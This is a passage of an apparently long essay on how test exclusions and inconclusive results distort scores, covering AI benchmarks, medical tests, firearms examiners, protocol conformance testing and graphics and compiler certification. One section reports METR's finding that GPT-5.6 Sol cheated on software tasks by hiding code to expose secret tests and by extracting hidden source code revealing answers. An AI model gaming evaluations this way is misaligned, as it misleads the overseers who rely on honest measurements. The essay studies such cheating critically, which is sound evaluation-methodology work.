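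Desai and colleagues told models to answer bAbI, a set of simple reasoning questions, with a single word. But 52 of the 1,000 questions asked for a two-step route, such as "west north", so a model that followed the instruction could not be marked correct on them. Of the 53 models, 47 scored zero on all 52. Discarding those answers for only one model would have favoured it over the others. The researchers removed bAbI and three other suites for every model, after finding that their rankings of three models on these suites disagreed with those from an established study.

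### How Inspect counts failed runs

UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* specifies which outcomes count toward Inspect's pass rate. If the model's answer is wrong, empty or in the wrong format, it stays in the denominator as a failure. A refusal also counts as a failure, unless the tester has chosen to treat refusals as errors. If a grading model gives a verdict Inspect cannot read, Inspect leaves the test out of the pass rate and records that the grader failed.

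The manual gives an example with four tests. The model answers one correctly and one incorrectly, the scoring program crashes on the third, and the grading model's verdict on the fourth is unreadable. If the tester has allowed the evaluation to continue after the crash, Inspect reports an accuracy of 50%, based on the first two tests. The worst-case score, which counts the other two as incorrect, is 25%.

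By default, the crash would have stopped the whole evaluation. This safeguard is useful because it forces the tester to deal with the error before reporting a score. Many testers relax it, since a long evaluation on unreliable connections might otherwise never finish. If a tester tolerates errors in up to 10% of tests, and a system hits errors in ten of 100 tests and passes 81 of the other 90, Inspect would report 90%, nine points above the worst-case score. The tester can instead have Inspect grade whatever the system had done before an error, which makes sense when crashing is one way to fail the test.

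By default, Inspect neither stops an evaluation nor tries again when a grader's verdict is unreadable. UK AISI reasonably treats an unreadable verdict as a failure of the measuring instrument, but such failures need not be random. For example, a grading model might refuse to assess dangerous material, which in a safety test would remove the answers in which the model under test had helped with a harmful request.

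Inspect counts missing verdicts, but its totals can omit them when each test has several runs. If one run passes and the grader fails on another, Inspect averages only the runs that have verdicts and gives the test a full score. The summary then shows one scored test and no unscored ones. A tester has to open the individual runs to find the missing verdict.

### Runs in which the model cheated

METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks. METR reports results as a 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that are forbidden in the task. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected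 cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

The estimate depends heavily on how METR counts those runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, METR's usual rule | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | none reported |

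METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Discarding the runs, which gives the middle figure, still assumes that their pass rate (d in the general formula for removal) equals the pass rate on the rest (k).

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 60 are honest passes, 20 are honest failures and 20 are cheating. Its score is 60% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. Discarding the cheating attempts gives 75%, which is much closer to the upper figure. The higher the model's pass rate on honest attempts, the closer discarding comes to counting all cheating as success.

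Models may also cheat most on tasks they can't solve. Suppose a model can honestly pass 60 of 100 tasks and cheats on 30 of the 40 it would otherwise fail. Even if the evaluator catches every case, discarding those 30 runs raises the model's score to 60 of 70, or 85.7%. Counting them as failures keeps the score at 60%.

Time horizons are especially sensitive to discarding runs because they depend on how quickly a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Measuring that requires results on tasks long enough for the model to fail often. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more. Discarding the runs in which the model cheated left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. The resulting interval for the model's time horizon had an upper limit of 11,400 hours,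 which is more than five years of full-time work.

METR's usual rule of counting a cheating run as a failure also has a weakness. It can underestimate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. This is risky when an evaluator is trying to find out whether a model is dangerous, though it is cautious when a company is advertising one. METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can influence how often models cheat, which makes the tester partly responsible. If an evaluator can close the loophole or state the rule more clearly, a new run would provide a result that can't be obtained by rescoring or discarding the old one.

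Without a reliable estimate, METR relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

### Unreadable results in medical tests

Medical researchers face the same choice when a diagnostic test gives no clear answer. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test correctly identifies. A test given to 100 patients with the disease might return 80 positive results, 10 negative and 10 unreadable. Its sensitivity is 80% if the unreadable results count as misses, 88.9% (80 of 90) if they are discarded, and 90% if they all count as positive. Discarding them again gives a figure close to the most favourable one.

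STARD, a guideline for reporting studies of diagnostic accuracy, requires researchers to state how they handled indeterminate results, such as a needle biopsy with too few cells to examine or a scan that falls between normal and clearly abnormal. The EQUATOR Network's *15. Indeterminate results* explains the rule and encourages researchers to report how often such results occurred and why. Some studies have reported frequencies as high as 40%. Leaving these results out can bias the estimate of a test's accuracy if they do not occur at random.

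The guideline allows researchers to leave indeterminate results out of the calculation, treat them as a separate category, or reclassify them all as wrong or all as right. The EQUATOR Network gives the example of a study of appendicitis in children that assumed the worst case. The researchers counted an indeterminate result as negative if the patient turned out to have appendicitis and as positive if the patient did not.

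A doctor could not follow that rule, because it requires knowing who is ill. A clinic might instead treat every unreadable result as negative, or treat every one as positive and order more tests. Suppose the same test is used on 100 healthy people and gives 85 negative results, 5 positive and 10 unreadable. Treating unreadable results as negative gives a sensitivity of 80% and clears 95% of healthy people. Treating them as positive raises sensitivity to 90% but clears only 85% of healthy people. The study's worst case combines the lower figure from each policy, so it is a useful bound, but no clinic would perform that way.

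### Inconclusive answers from firearms examiners

Some fields have an official category for unclear results, such as the "inconclusive" verdict in protocol testing. Forensic firearms examiners compare bullets or cartridge cases and report an identification (the same gun fired them), an elimination (different guns fired them), or an inconclusive result if they cannot tell. Courts consider the error rates of such methods, so researchers have argued for years about how to count inconclusive results.

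*Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) reports an FBI Laboratory study in which 173 examiners made 8,640 comparisons. It gives enough detail to calculate the error rate under each rule. The table counts an answer as a definite error only if the examiner made an identification when the guns were different or an elimination when the gun was the same.

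| Comparison | Definite errors | Inconclusive counted as no error | Inconclusive left out | Inconclusive counted as error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullets, different guns | 20 | 0.7% | 2.0% | 66.2% |
| Bullets, same gun | 41 | 2.9% | 3.7% | 23.4% |
| Cartridge cases, different guns | 26 | 0.9% | 1.9% | 51.5% |
| Cartridge cases, same gun | 25 | 1.8% | 2.3% | 25.6% |

Here, leaving out inconclusive answers makes the examiners look worse, because a smaller denominator raises the error rate. It also raises a pass rate, which is why leaving out unreadable results made the medical test look better. Anyone who wants a low error rate therefore has a reason to keep inconclusive answers in the total without counting them as errors. According to *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022), researchers almost always count them as correct, but practice differs between fields. *Psychometric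 Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior* (2019) notes that a well-known FBI fingerprint study left them out when it calculated a false positive rate of 0.1% and a false negative rate of 7.5%, so those rates are not directly comparable with the usual firearms rates.

Monson and colleagues defend the usual firearms rule. They argue that an inconclusive answer can't be false because it makes no claim about which gun fired a bullet. Dirt, damage or hard metal can leave too few marks for anyone to decide, and an examiner who admits this avoids a guess that could help convict an innocent person. *Blind testing in firearms* compares inconclusive answers to the detection limit of a chemical test, but warns that they may indicate an error when the evidence should have supported a conclusion.

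That possibility is the main objection to the usual rule. *The Neglected Error* (2024) cites Scurich's argument that inconclusive answers should not be "a pass", and adds that choosing "inconclusive" over an elimination could arbitrarily lower the false negative rate. An examiner who would wrongly eliminate a matching gun can avoid the error by answering "inconclusive". In *Inconclusives, errors, and error rates in forensic firearms analysis*, Dorfman and Valliant (2022) argue that existing studies can at most provide bounds on the potential error rates, and that these are much larger than the published rates, which are typically below 1%.

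A low error rate is also a poor measure of how often examiners reach the right answer. In *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023) studied 228 examiners who made 1,811 comparisons, and 21.1% of the answers were inconclusive. Excluding inconclusive answers, examiners correctly eliminated 99.1% of cartridge cases from different guns, but counting them lowered the figure to 63.5%. For cartridge cases from the same gun, the share correctly identified fell only from 99.9% to 93.4%.

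The difference arose because examiners gave inconclusive answers to 35.9% of the comparisons from different guns but only 6.5% of those from the same gun. The inconclusive answers clearly weren't random. Discarding them also hid the effect of difficulty. Beretta pistols usually leave fewer marks than HiPoint pistols, and examiners correctly identified 87.4% of Beretta matches and 99.3% of HiPoint matches. Without the inconclusive answers, the rates were almost identical, at 99.8% and 100%.

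Guyll and colleagues illustrate the problem with two hypothetical methods, each tested on 100 matching pairs. One identifies all 100, while the other identifies one and calls the other 99 inconclusive. If inconclusive answers are left out, both methods have a sensitivity of 100%. But Guyll and colleagues also see a use for that calculation when two studies have very different shares of inconclusive answers because one used harder comparisons.

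Counting every inconclusive answer as an error goes too far in the other direction, since some evidence is too poor to support a conclusion. One proposal is to have a panel of experts decide which comparisons had enough marks to support one, but panels also make mistakes. Monson and colleagues describe a palm-print study with 45 cases in which an examiner reported an identification but the consensus was exclusion. The consensus was wrong in 36 of them.

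Some inconclusive answers reflect a laboratory's rules more than the evidence or the examiner's skill. In the FBI Laboratory study, 7% of examiners worked under policies that did not let them eliminate a gun on the basis of fine marks alone. These examiners could correctly see that two bullets differed and still have to answer "inconclusive". The policy is an outside constraint, much like a fault in the test setup, when the claim is about the examiner's eyesight and judgement, but it is part of the system under test when the claim is about the reports that a court receives from that laboratory.

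## How protocol conformance testing handles exclusions

Laboratories that test communication protocols also record some results as inconclusive, but they follow written rules that cover every reason for leaving a test out. A protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages between machines. According to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) guide *Tutorial on protocol conformance testing* (1991), protocol standards contain so many options that developers can't support them all, so they sell products that support a selection. A laboratory therefore has to tailor the test suite to most products it tests.

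The rules come from ISO/IEC 9646, a multi-part international standard. ISO and IEC wrote it for Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a family of protocols intended to let computers from different makers work together. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (1994) is the first part, and the telecommunications standards body ITU-T (1995) published a technically matching text. The tests are meant to make it more likely that different products will work together. They don't measure speed, robustness or reliability.

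### The supplier's declaration

Before testing, the supplier fills in a Protocol Implementation Conformance Statement, or PICS, which lists the features the product has. The blank form belongs to the protocol standard. The people who write the standard or its test suite also write the questions, so a supplier can't leave an awkward feature off the form. The form gives each feature one of five statuses:

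- Mandatory: every conforming product must have the feature.
- Optional: a product may omit the feature, but if it has the feature, it must follow the standard.
- Conditional: the status depends on the supplier's other answers.
- Prohibited: the product must not use the feature in a given context.
- Not applicable: the standard sets no requirement in that context.

According to ETSI's tutorial, a feature is optional unless the standard explicitly makes it mandatory. The laboratory tests the product only against the features on the completed form.

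The supplier fills in a second form, called a PIXIT, with practical details such as the product's network address and the length of its timers. This form can also show that the laboratory has no way of testing a feature the product has. The two forms therefore separate two of the reasons for removal that AI papers often mix: the product lacks the feature (PICS), or the laboratory can't test it (PIXIT).

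### Checking the declaration against minimum requirements

The laboratory next compares the PICS with the standard's rules about which features a product must have and which combinations it may offer. This check, called the static conformance review, involves only documents.

The computer scientist Jan Tretmans gives an example from the OSI transport protocol, which has several classes of service. A supplier who implements class 4, which can detect and recover from transmission errors, must also implement the simpler class 2. Class 2 is therefore a conditional feature on the form, and it becomes mandatory when the supplier answers yes to class 4.

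Suppose a product handles class 4 well but its implementation of class 2 is faulty. Without the rule, the supplier could answer no to class 2, the laboratory would drop the class 2 tests, and the product could pass all the others. The rule makes that answer a violation of the standard, so the supplier could avoid the class 2 tests only by giving up class 4 as well, leaving a much less capable product to sell.

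Other rules limit a supplier's choice within a group of options. ARC-IT's *Notes on Protocol Implementation Conformance Statements (PICS)*, from a reference design for road traffic systems, describes one status that requires at least one feature from a group and another that requires exactly one. Under either rule, a supplier can't answer no to every feature in the group.

The ARC-IT notes also let a supplier explain why a product lacks a mandatory feature. The explanation may help a buyer, but the product still does not meet the requirement. AI developers who explain why they skipped a test often also leave it out of the score.

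If the review finds a problem, the laboratory must describe it in the test report. Under ETSI's *Guidance on the production and completion of System Conformance Test Report (SCTR)* (1994), the description should identify the item on the form, the requirement and how the product departs from it. The laboratory may add an objective statement of how the problem could affect users.

### Selecting tests and checking the product

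The laboratory selects tests by applying a rule to the supplier's answers. For example, a test of how a product switches between two features might apply only if the supplier has said that the product supports both. Two laboratories with the same answers should therefore select the same tests, whatever they think of the product. The laboratory then drops any selected tests that it can't run on this product. Under ETSI's guidance, it should check before finishing that it has selected every appropriate test and no others.

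A supplier could pass the static review by claiming a feature that the product lacks, so capability tests check that the product has the claimed features. Because these tests are brief, the laboratory also runs behavior tests, which examine in much more detail whether those features follow the standard. ITU-T warns that capability tests alone are not enough to support a claim of conformance.

Capability tests cover all mandatory features and the optional ones that the supplier claims. A note in ISO/IEC's definitions makes clear that they do not cover optional features that the supplier says the product lacks. The tests can therefore reveal that a claimed feature is missing, but they cannot reveal an optional feature that the supplier wrongly says is absent.

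Suppose a product has an optional compression feature that sometimes corrupts messages. If the supplier says the product supports compression, the laboratory tests the feature and will probably find the fault. If the supplier says it doesn't, the laboratory drops the compression tests without checking whether that is true. The fault might still appear in another test, because a product fails any test in which it sends a message that breaks the standard.

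### Pass, fail and inconclusive

A product passes a test if its behavior gives evidence that it meets the requirement and none of that behavior is invalid. It fails if it breaks the requirement or does anything else the standard forbids during the test. The result is inconclusive if the laboratory can't justify either verdict. For example, a test might need to interrupt a long connection, but the product may close the connection first, as the standard allows. The laboratory then hasn't seen how the product handles an interruption.

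ITU-T distinguishes an inconclusive result from an error in the test. An inconclusive result is one of the outcomes the test's designers anticipated. If something happens that they did not anticipate, the laboratory records a test error or an abnormal termination instead of a verdict. ITU-T also distinguishes an error in the published test from an error in the program the laboratory uses to run it. Zhu and colleagues could have used this distinction in AOS-Bench, where sound graders stopped working after the researchers moved them to a new environment.

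### What the 1993 guidelines require in a report

The test report for each protocol lists every test in the published suite, in the suite's order, including those the laboratory did not select. For each test, it records whether the laboratory selected it, whether it ran to completion, the verdict, and any observations.

OIW's *Stable Implementation Agreements for Open Systems Interconnection Protocols* (1993), from a workshop on implementing OSI standards, explains how to fill in these columns. The table restates its guidelines in plain words.

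| Situation | Selected? | Run? | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product lacks the feature | No | Blank | Recommended: the rule that removed the test |
| The feature does not apply | No | Blank | Recommended: the rule that removed the test |
| The published test is defective, whether or not the protocol standard is also at fault | Yes | Not run | Required: the error and the evidence for it |
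| The laboratory's version of the test is defective | Yes | Not run | Required: the error and the evidence for it |
| The test has no known defect, but the result is inconclusive | Yes | Run | Required: a justification specific to the test |
| The test is sound and achieves its purpose | Yes | Run | Required unless the verdict is a pass |
| The test is defective, but the laboratory can work around the fault | Yes | Run | Required: an analysis by hand and a justification for the new verdict |

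The guidelines ask for the least explanation when a test does not apply. Readers should assume that a blank observation column means the supplier's PICS removed the test. If the PIXIT removed it, the laboratory must cite the rule that did so. This distinction is sensible because a reader can find a missing feature in the PICS but might never suspect that a product has a feature the laboratory could not test.

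The entries are the same whether a product lacks an optional feature or the feature does not apply to it. A supplier chooses to omit an optional feature, while a feature usually becomes inapplicable because of another answer in the PICS. To tell the two cases apart, a reader has to check the selection rule or the PICS.

A laboratory that calls a test defective must provide much more justification. It must cite a defect report or official documentation from the test equipment supplier, or a corrective action. If the supplier disagrees, the laboratory must argue its case from the protocol standard or a profile (an agreed selection of options). It must also explain fully why the product's behavior was valid.

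When a result is inconclusive, the laboratory must analyse what the product did. Its justification must show that there is no evidence that the product broke the standard, no known effect on the product's ability to work with other products, and no evidence that the test was defective. This requirement partly addresses the objection to inconclusive answers in firearms studies, that an examiner could give one to avoid an error.

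In these reports, "not run" can mean that a laboratory started or even finished the test, then found a defect that made an accurate verdict impossible. The 1993 guidelines use the label only for errors in a test. ETSI's guidance contains a similar table but says elsewhere that a laboratory should also use "not run" when its equipment does not include the test. The label therefore does not always identify the cause, but the laboratory has to give the reason as an observation.

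ETSI also warns about workarounds, which let a laboratory reach a verdict despite a defective test. If laboratories use different workarounds, their results may no longer be comparable. ETSI regards any workaround used without international agreement as a violation of ISO/IEC 9646.

### A sample report

The following report is for an invented messaging product.

| Test | Selected? | Run? | Verdict | Observation |
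|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges a message | Yes | Yes | Pass | |
| Compresses a message | No | | | The supplier's PICS answers no to compression. |
| Changes the compression level | No | | | This test applies only to products with compression. |
| Rejects a message that is too long | Yes | No | | Test error, defect report 27. The test sends a message of permitted length, so the product was right to accept it. |
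| Resumes after an interruption | Yes | Yes | Inconclusive | The product closed the connection before the interruption, as the standard allows. The log shows no violation and no fault in the test. |

This report shows why the product passed only one of the five tests. The compression rows describe the product, and the fourth row describes a faulty test. The last row leaves open whether connections resume after an interruption, so a buyer who needs that should ask for another test.

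The summary of the whole system is less informative because ETSI's form has no field for the number of tests in the suite. The form records how many tests were run, passed, failed and were inconclusive. Here, two tests were run, of which one passed and one was inconclusive. The pass rate is 50% if the inconclusive result counts in the denominator and 100% if it doesn't, while the worst-case score is 20%.

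The detailed report also gives the product's overall status. If the PICS meets the minimum requirements and there are no failures, the status is that the product "has not been shown by conformance assessment to be non-conforming". The wording is clumsy but accurate, since tests can't prove that a product has no errors. The invented product, with a single pass, would receive the same status as a product that passed all five tests.

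### Where a supplier can still hide a weakness

The supplier writes the declaration that removes most inapplicable tests, and may also run the tests. ETSI's tutorial allows the laboratory to belong to the supplier, a user of the product or an independent company. The procedures are the same in each case, but a supplier testing its own product has more reason to interpret a doubtful result favourably.

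Completing the PICS before the official tests does not guarantee that the supplier chooses exclusions without knowing the results. ISO/IEC intends suppliers to test their own products with the published suites, so a supplier can run the whole suite privately, find that an optional feature fails, answer "no" for that feature on the PICS and then send the product to an independent laboratory. The laboratory would follow every rule and still leave out the tests that the supplier knew the product would fail.

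A supplier can hide the fault in its compression feature by declaring in the PICS that the product lacks compression, but it then gives up the chance to advertise compression. Buyers can see the declaration in the PICS, and ETSI's form states that nobody may reproduce the detailed report without the PICS and PIXIT attached. This check works best when buyers read the PICS or someone compares it with the advertising.

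Buyers can also reduce the number of features a supplier may decline by requiring products to meet a profile. A profile combines one or more protocol standards for a particular use, and it can make a feature mandatory even if the original standard leaves it optional. It can also require a product to have a feature without requiring anyone to use it. If a file transfer profile required compression, the supplier of the faulty product could not avoid the compression tests and still claim to meet the profile.

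Even when every supplier is honest, two products that meet the same standard can fail to work together fully, partly because they may support different options. ITU-T advises buyers to compare the products' conformance statements and to try connecting the products. Some features that a supplier declares also go untested, because the laboratory can't observe or control the relevant part of the product. A laboratory can write a special test for such a feature, but ITU-T does not accept these tests as a basis for judging whether the whole product conforms.

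An overall result without failures also shows little about coverage, the share of the suite that was run. Suppose a suite has 300 tests. One product has every optional feature and passes all 300. Another has only the mandatory features, so its laboratory selects 120 tests, and the product passes them all. Both have a pass rate of 100% and the same conformance status, but the second product's coverage is 40%.

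The second result would be inflated if an advertisement presented it as covering the whole suite and the product would have failed some of the other tests. Readers can calculate coverage by counting the rows in the detailed report, but not from the system summary.

Repeated runs are another possible source of bias. ITU-T acknowledges that a laboratory may not get the same outcomes every time it runs a suite, and calls for careful rules about repeating a test before recording a verdict. The report has room for only one final verdict per test, so if a product failed a test and then passed when it was repeated, most readers might see only the pass. An auditor could still discover the earlier failure, because the laboratory must keep enough information to produce a log of what happened.

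### What carries over to AI systems

AI evaluators could adopt the rule that a report must list every test and give a reason for each one that did not count. This would have helped with the 23 tasks that OpenAI left out of SWE-bench Verified, for which it gave varying explanations. Under the 1993 guidelines, the company would have had to classify each task separately. A task that needed something OpenAI's machines lacked would be a limit of the test setup, while a task with an unreliable grader would need a defect report.

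The guidelines also set a useful standard of evidence for removing tests. Applied to coding evaluations, it would require an evaluator who calls a task defective to show that the model's answer was valid, not just that the grader was strict. This takes more work than removing every task an auditor has flagged.

Capability tests would help with features that a developer can declare clearly. Fara-7B has no drag command, so if its developer declared that it supports dragging, a short test would show that the declaration was false. UI-TARS-1.5-7B has the command but failed every dragging test. If its developer declared that it doesn't support dragging, testers following ISO/IEC 9646 would drop those tests without checking the declaration. AI evaluators should check such declarations against the agent's list of commands, which usually takes little effort.

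The static conformance review is much harder to copy for AI systems, because they rarely have a written list of required features. Without one, an evaluator has nothing to check the developer's answers against, and the developer of a web agent could declare dragging, calendars and pop-up windows unsupported, one after another. Protocols have minimum requirements because suppliers need their products to work together. Users of AI systems want many different things, so no single minimum would suit them all.

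Minimum requirements for a particular use are more realistic. A delivery company that buys web agents could require any agent that handles delivery forms to be able to draw a signature too. The transport protocol has a similar rule, which requires any product that supports class 4 to support class 2. The company would have to write its rules itself or agree on them with other buyers, and it should do so before developers learn which tests their agents fail.

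Yes-or-no declarations also suit protocols better than general-purpose models. A supplier can usually say whether a product implements class 2. GPT-4o accepts images, but it seems to have answered only about 5% of the image questions in Humanity's Last Exam correctly. Its developer would have to answer yes to image input, and buyers would learn almost nothing from that about how well the model reads a diagram. When an ability varies by degree, evaluators can use the declaration to decide whether a test applies, but they need the test results to judge how good the system is.

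Conformance testing and AI evaluation also differ in how their results are used. In conformance testing, one failure is enough to change a product's status, and suppliers aim for none. AI developers expect failures and use pass rates to rank their models, which tailored conformance reports were never designed to do.

Accepting a "no" without testing it is especially unsafe when the feature is a dangerous ability. A protocol supplier who says a product lacks a feature loses a selling point, which is some reason to trust the answer. But an AI developer who says a model can't help someone build a weapon makes the model look safer and avoids expensive tests. The evaluator should run those tests anyway, because they are the only direct check on whether the answer is true.

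## Exclusion rules for compilers, graphics drivers, security settings and web pages

Under ISO/IEC 9646, a supplier can remove tests by declaring that its product lacks a feature, and buyers have to notice what is missing. Official test schemes for other kinds of software have different rules about who may exclude a test, what evidence that person needs, how the exclusion affects the result and what outsiders can see. These rules determine how easily a supplier can turn a failure into an exclusion.

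### Ada compilers

Ada is a programming language that the US Department of Defense commissioned in the 1970s. A compiler translates programs into instructions that a computer can run. Laboratories validated Ada compilers by running them on an official suite of small test programs. A compiler passed some tests by producing a program that ran correctly, and others by reporting a mistake deliberately included in the test program.

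The scheme has two kinds of exclusion. An inapplicable test uses a feature that the language standard makes optional, or depends on behavior that the standard leaves up to each compiler. A withdrawn test is one that the suite's maintainers have removed for every compiler because it is defective.

In an early validation of an IBM mainframe compiler, the suite had 2,279 tests, but its maintainers had withdrawn 16. The laboratory excluded another 278 because they needed more precision in calculations with fractions than the compiler supported. It processed the remaining 1,985 and found that 41 did not apply either. The compiler passed the other 1,944, so its pass rate was 100% of the applicable tests and its coverage was 85.3% of the full suite.

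The 278 exclusions are easy to check. Ada lets each compiler set its own maximum precision, and every program can read that maximum from a standard constant. If IBM had understated the maximum to avoid tests, its customers' programs could not have used the extra digits either.

Excluding the other 41 tests depended more on judgment, because the laboratory had already processed them and an evaluator could by then be tempted to excuse a failure. But the laboratory, not IBM, made the decision, and the counts appeared in a public report.

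The published report on another compiler breaks the results down by chapter of the language manual. The compiler passed 2,116 of the 2,399 tests (88%) and failed none, while 264 were inapplicable and 19 were withdrawn. A buyer who saw only these totals would not know that 225 of the inapplicable tests came from two of the 12 chapters. In one of those, on declarations and types, the compiler passed 222 of 330 tests (67%).

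A later report, on a compiler for the revised language Ada 95, lists unsupported features, including real-time functions and object-oriented programming, under a separate heading from inapplicable tests. This makes it harder to label a test inapplicable when the compiler has not yet implemented the feature being tested.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Programming languages — Ada*, a 1999 standard, sets requirements for the laboratory, its procedures, the test suite and the certificate. It is mainly for independent laboratories, although suppliers and buyers can use parts of it. As in protocol testing, the supplier can test its own product first. But knowing about failures in advance is of limited use in Ada, because the supplier can't withdraw a test and the language standard determines which features are optional.

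### Java's exclude list

Jakarta EE is a set of specifications for business software written in Java. The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, oversees the specifications, and several companies sell or give away products that implement them. Each specification has a Technology Compatibility Kit (TCK), the test suite a product must pass to be certified as compatible. The foundation's *Jakarta EE TCK Process 1.4.2* (2026) sets out the current rules.

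A company that thinks a test is wrong can challenge it by opening an issue with the specification's developers. If the developers agree that the test gives invalid results, they add it to an official exclude list. According to Jakarta EE, they must immediately release a new version of the suite with the updated list. After that, no one has to pass the test to be certified.

A company therefore can't get an exemption that its competitors don't get. OpenAI left 23 tasks out of SWE-bench Verified while some competitors kept them. Under Java's rule, the suite's owner would have dropped those tasks for every model or for none.

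If the developers reject a challenge, the company can appeal. The Eclipse Foundation distinguishes appeals on technical grounds from complaints that the developers did not follow the process, and the complaints go to the Jakarta EE Specification Committee.

The rules favour the company in a deadlock. Most TCK user guides, as quoted in an Eclipse Foundation message, recommend excluding a disputed test if the developers can't reach consensus for a prolonged period, then settling the dispute in a future revision of the specification. The committee also let projects accept challenges automatically after a set time. According to the Eclipse Foundation, it advised them to allow enough time for members who were away and to document every decision in the issue.

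This default makes sense because a product must pass every remaining test, and one bad test could block a sound product indefinitely. But a test can also be removed because nobody had time to defend it. This is most likely when several companies' products fail the test, since none of them gains from keeping it. Even if the list treats every company equally, it would then hide a fault that they all share.

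A 2022 dispute over tests for Jakarta Concurrency, a specification for running tasks at the same time, shows why repairing a test can be harder than excluding it. Some of the tests relied on remote EJBs, components that a program can call from another machine. The Web Profile, a smaller selection of Jakarta EE features, does not support remote EJBs, according to an Eclipse Foundation message. The tests used them only as a way to run and did not check the remote EJBs themselves.

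A product that followed the Web Profile would therefore fail tests of a feature it had, because it lacked another feature that it didn't need. The tests applied to the product, but their design was faulty. The developers proposed replacing the remote components with local ones, but the rules at the time prohibited adding or changing tests in a release that updated the exclude list. The committee granted an exception because the repair left the purpose of the tests unchanged, according to its July 2022 minutes (Jakarta EE, 2022).

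The ban on changes stops anyone from weakening a test while claiming to fix it. It also made exclusion the easier option, which would have removed the tests even for products that could run them.

### Graphics drivers and "not supported"

Vulkan is a standard that lets games and other programs control graphics processors through a driver, the software that connects the two. The Khronos Group, an industry body whose members include many makers of these processors, owns the standard. Driver suppliers run the Vulkan conformance suite themselves and submit the results.

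According to *Vulkan CTS README*, the suite's instructions, a driver passes if every test ends with one of five results: pass, not supported, waiver, quality warning or compatibility warning. The result is "not supported" when the driver reports that it lacks the feature the test needs.

The driver itself produces that report. Programs use the same information to determine which features are available, so a driver that hides a faulty feature from the tests normally hides it from games as well. A supplier could still try to test one version of the driver and sell another. Khronos Group's *Conformance Process* (2024) addresses this by requiring products sold under a Vulkan certification to have the same features, limits and extensions (optional additions to the standard) as the product tested.

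Suppose a processor corrupts images when it uses a certain kind of compression. The supplier can switch off that compression and get "not supported" on every test of it, but must then also leave it switched off in the product it sells. A protocol supplier that declares a feature unsupported loses only the chance to advertise it. If web agents followed the rule for processors, a developer who declared dragging unsupported would have to remove the drag command before selling the agent.

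The rules on allowed results do not limit how many tests may end as not supported. The Vulkan standard limits this indirectly by requiring a minimum set of features. Igalia's *Turnip is Vulkan 1.1 Conformant*, about an open-source driver for Qualcomm processors, explains that drivers can go well beyond this minimum. Two drivers with the same certification can therefore have very different coverage.

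### Waivers and changes to the tests

Waivers are more open to abuse because they can excuse a test that the driver attempts and fails. Khronos's general rules describe a waiver as a response to a possible bug in the tests. The supplier must identify and describe the bug and submit the code that fixes it. Khronos forbids changes that work around a fault or limitation in the product.

In practice, a waiver can cover a product's limitations as well as mistakes in tests. One entry in the suite's waiver file concerns processors from Imagination Technologies that cannot correctly filter certain textures with 32-bit values. A texture is an image that a program applies to a surface, and filtering blends its colours. Accepting such a limitation can be reasonable, since a company can't repair a chip after selling it. But a driver with the waiver can receive the same certification as one that passes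 the tests.

The waiver file at least makes the exemption specific by listing the supplier, the tests and the reason, and linking to a discussion of the problem. According to the *Vulkan CTS README*, the waiver applies only to the named supplier and devices.

The instructions also let suppliers run the suite with only the listed command options, and require them to submit the full logs and every change they made to the code. A supplier that corrects a bug in a test can use the correction in a submission only after Khronos accepts it into the official suite. Other companies then receive the same corrected test.

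Competitors review the submissions, and have 30 days to do so for an ordinary Vulkan submission. They can object that results are incorrect, that changes to the tests are inappropriate, or that the submission covers products it shouldn't. Khronos Group appoints at least five reviewers from outside the submitting company to consider an objection. Competitors have a reason to look for faults, but the default again favours the supplier, because the submission succeeds if the reviewers neither settle the objection nor extend the period in time.

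The public sees much less than the reviewers do. A copy of the conformance list on the website Design & Reuse gives each supplier, product, processor, operating system and suite version, but not the number of unsupported tests. Some entries do not identify the product. In March 2024, Qualcomm listed an "undisclosed product" and Intel listed a "Confidential Product" with a confidential processor.

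### Other ways to limit exclusions

Khronos uses different rules for some of its other standards, such as SYCL, a standard for writing programs that run on several kinds of processor. SYCL suppliers can skip tests that their hardware or underlying software can't pass, but they must justify each omission, and a working group decides whether to accept it. This relies more on reviewers' judgment than the Vulkan system, which uses the driver's own list of features to remove most inapplicable tests.

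OpenVG, a standard for drawing shapes and text, limits how many of a driver's configurations can be excluded. A driver offers several configurations, such as different colour formats, and the supplier marks each as conformant or not. Only the conformant ones must pass the tests, but they must make up at least half of the total. The rule is simple to check, although a supplier could satisfy it by adding a few easy configurations.

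An older set of tests for OpenGL ES, a graphics standard for phones and other small devices, allowed a few failures instead. A product had to pass a core set of tests but could fail up to seven in another group. This gives a supplier less reason to relabel a failure, because a product can still pass with a few. But all seven failures could concern the same important function.

### Security settings and the nine XCCDF results

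Organisations use checklists to check whether their computers have secure settings. A rule might require passwords of at least 12 characters or forbid an outdated network service. XCCDF is a format for writing these checklists and recording the results. *Specification for the Extensible Configuration Checklist Description Format (XCCDF) Version 1.2* (Waltermire, Schmidt and colleagues, 2011) defines nine possible results for a rule. Waltermire, Schmidt and colleagues updated the specification in March 2012 but kept the same version number.

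The table shows how the 2011 edition scores each result.

| Result | Meaning | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| pass | The system meets the rule | Counts as a pass |
| fixed | The system failed, and then a person or program corrected it | Counts as a pass |
| fail | The system does not meet the rule | Counts against the system |
| error | The tool could not finish the check, for example because it lacked permission | Counts against the system |
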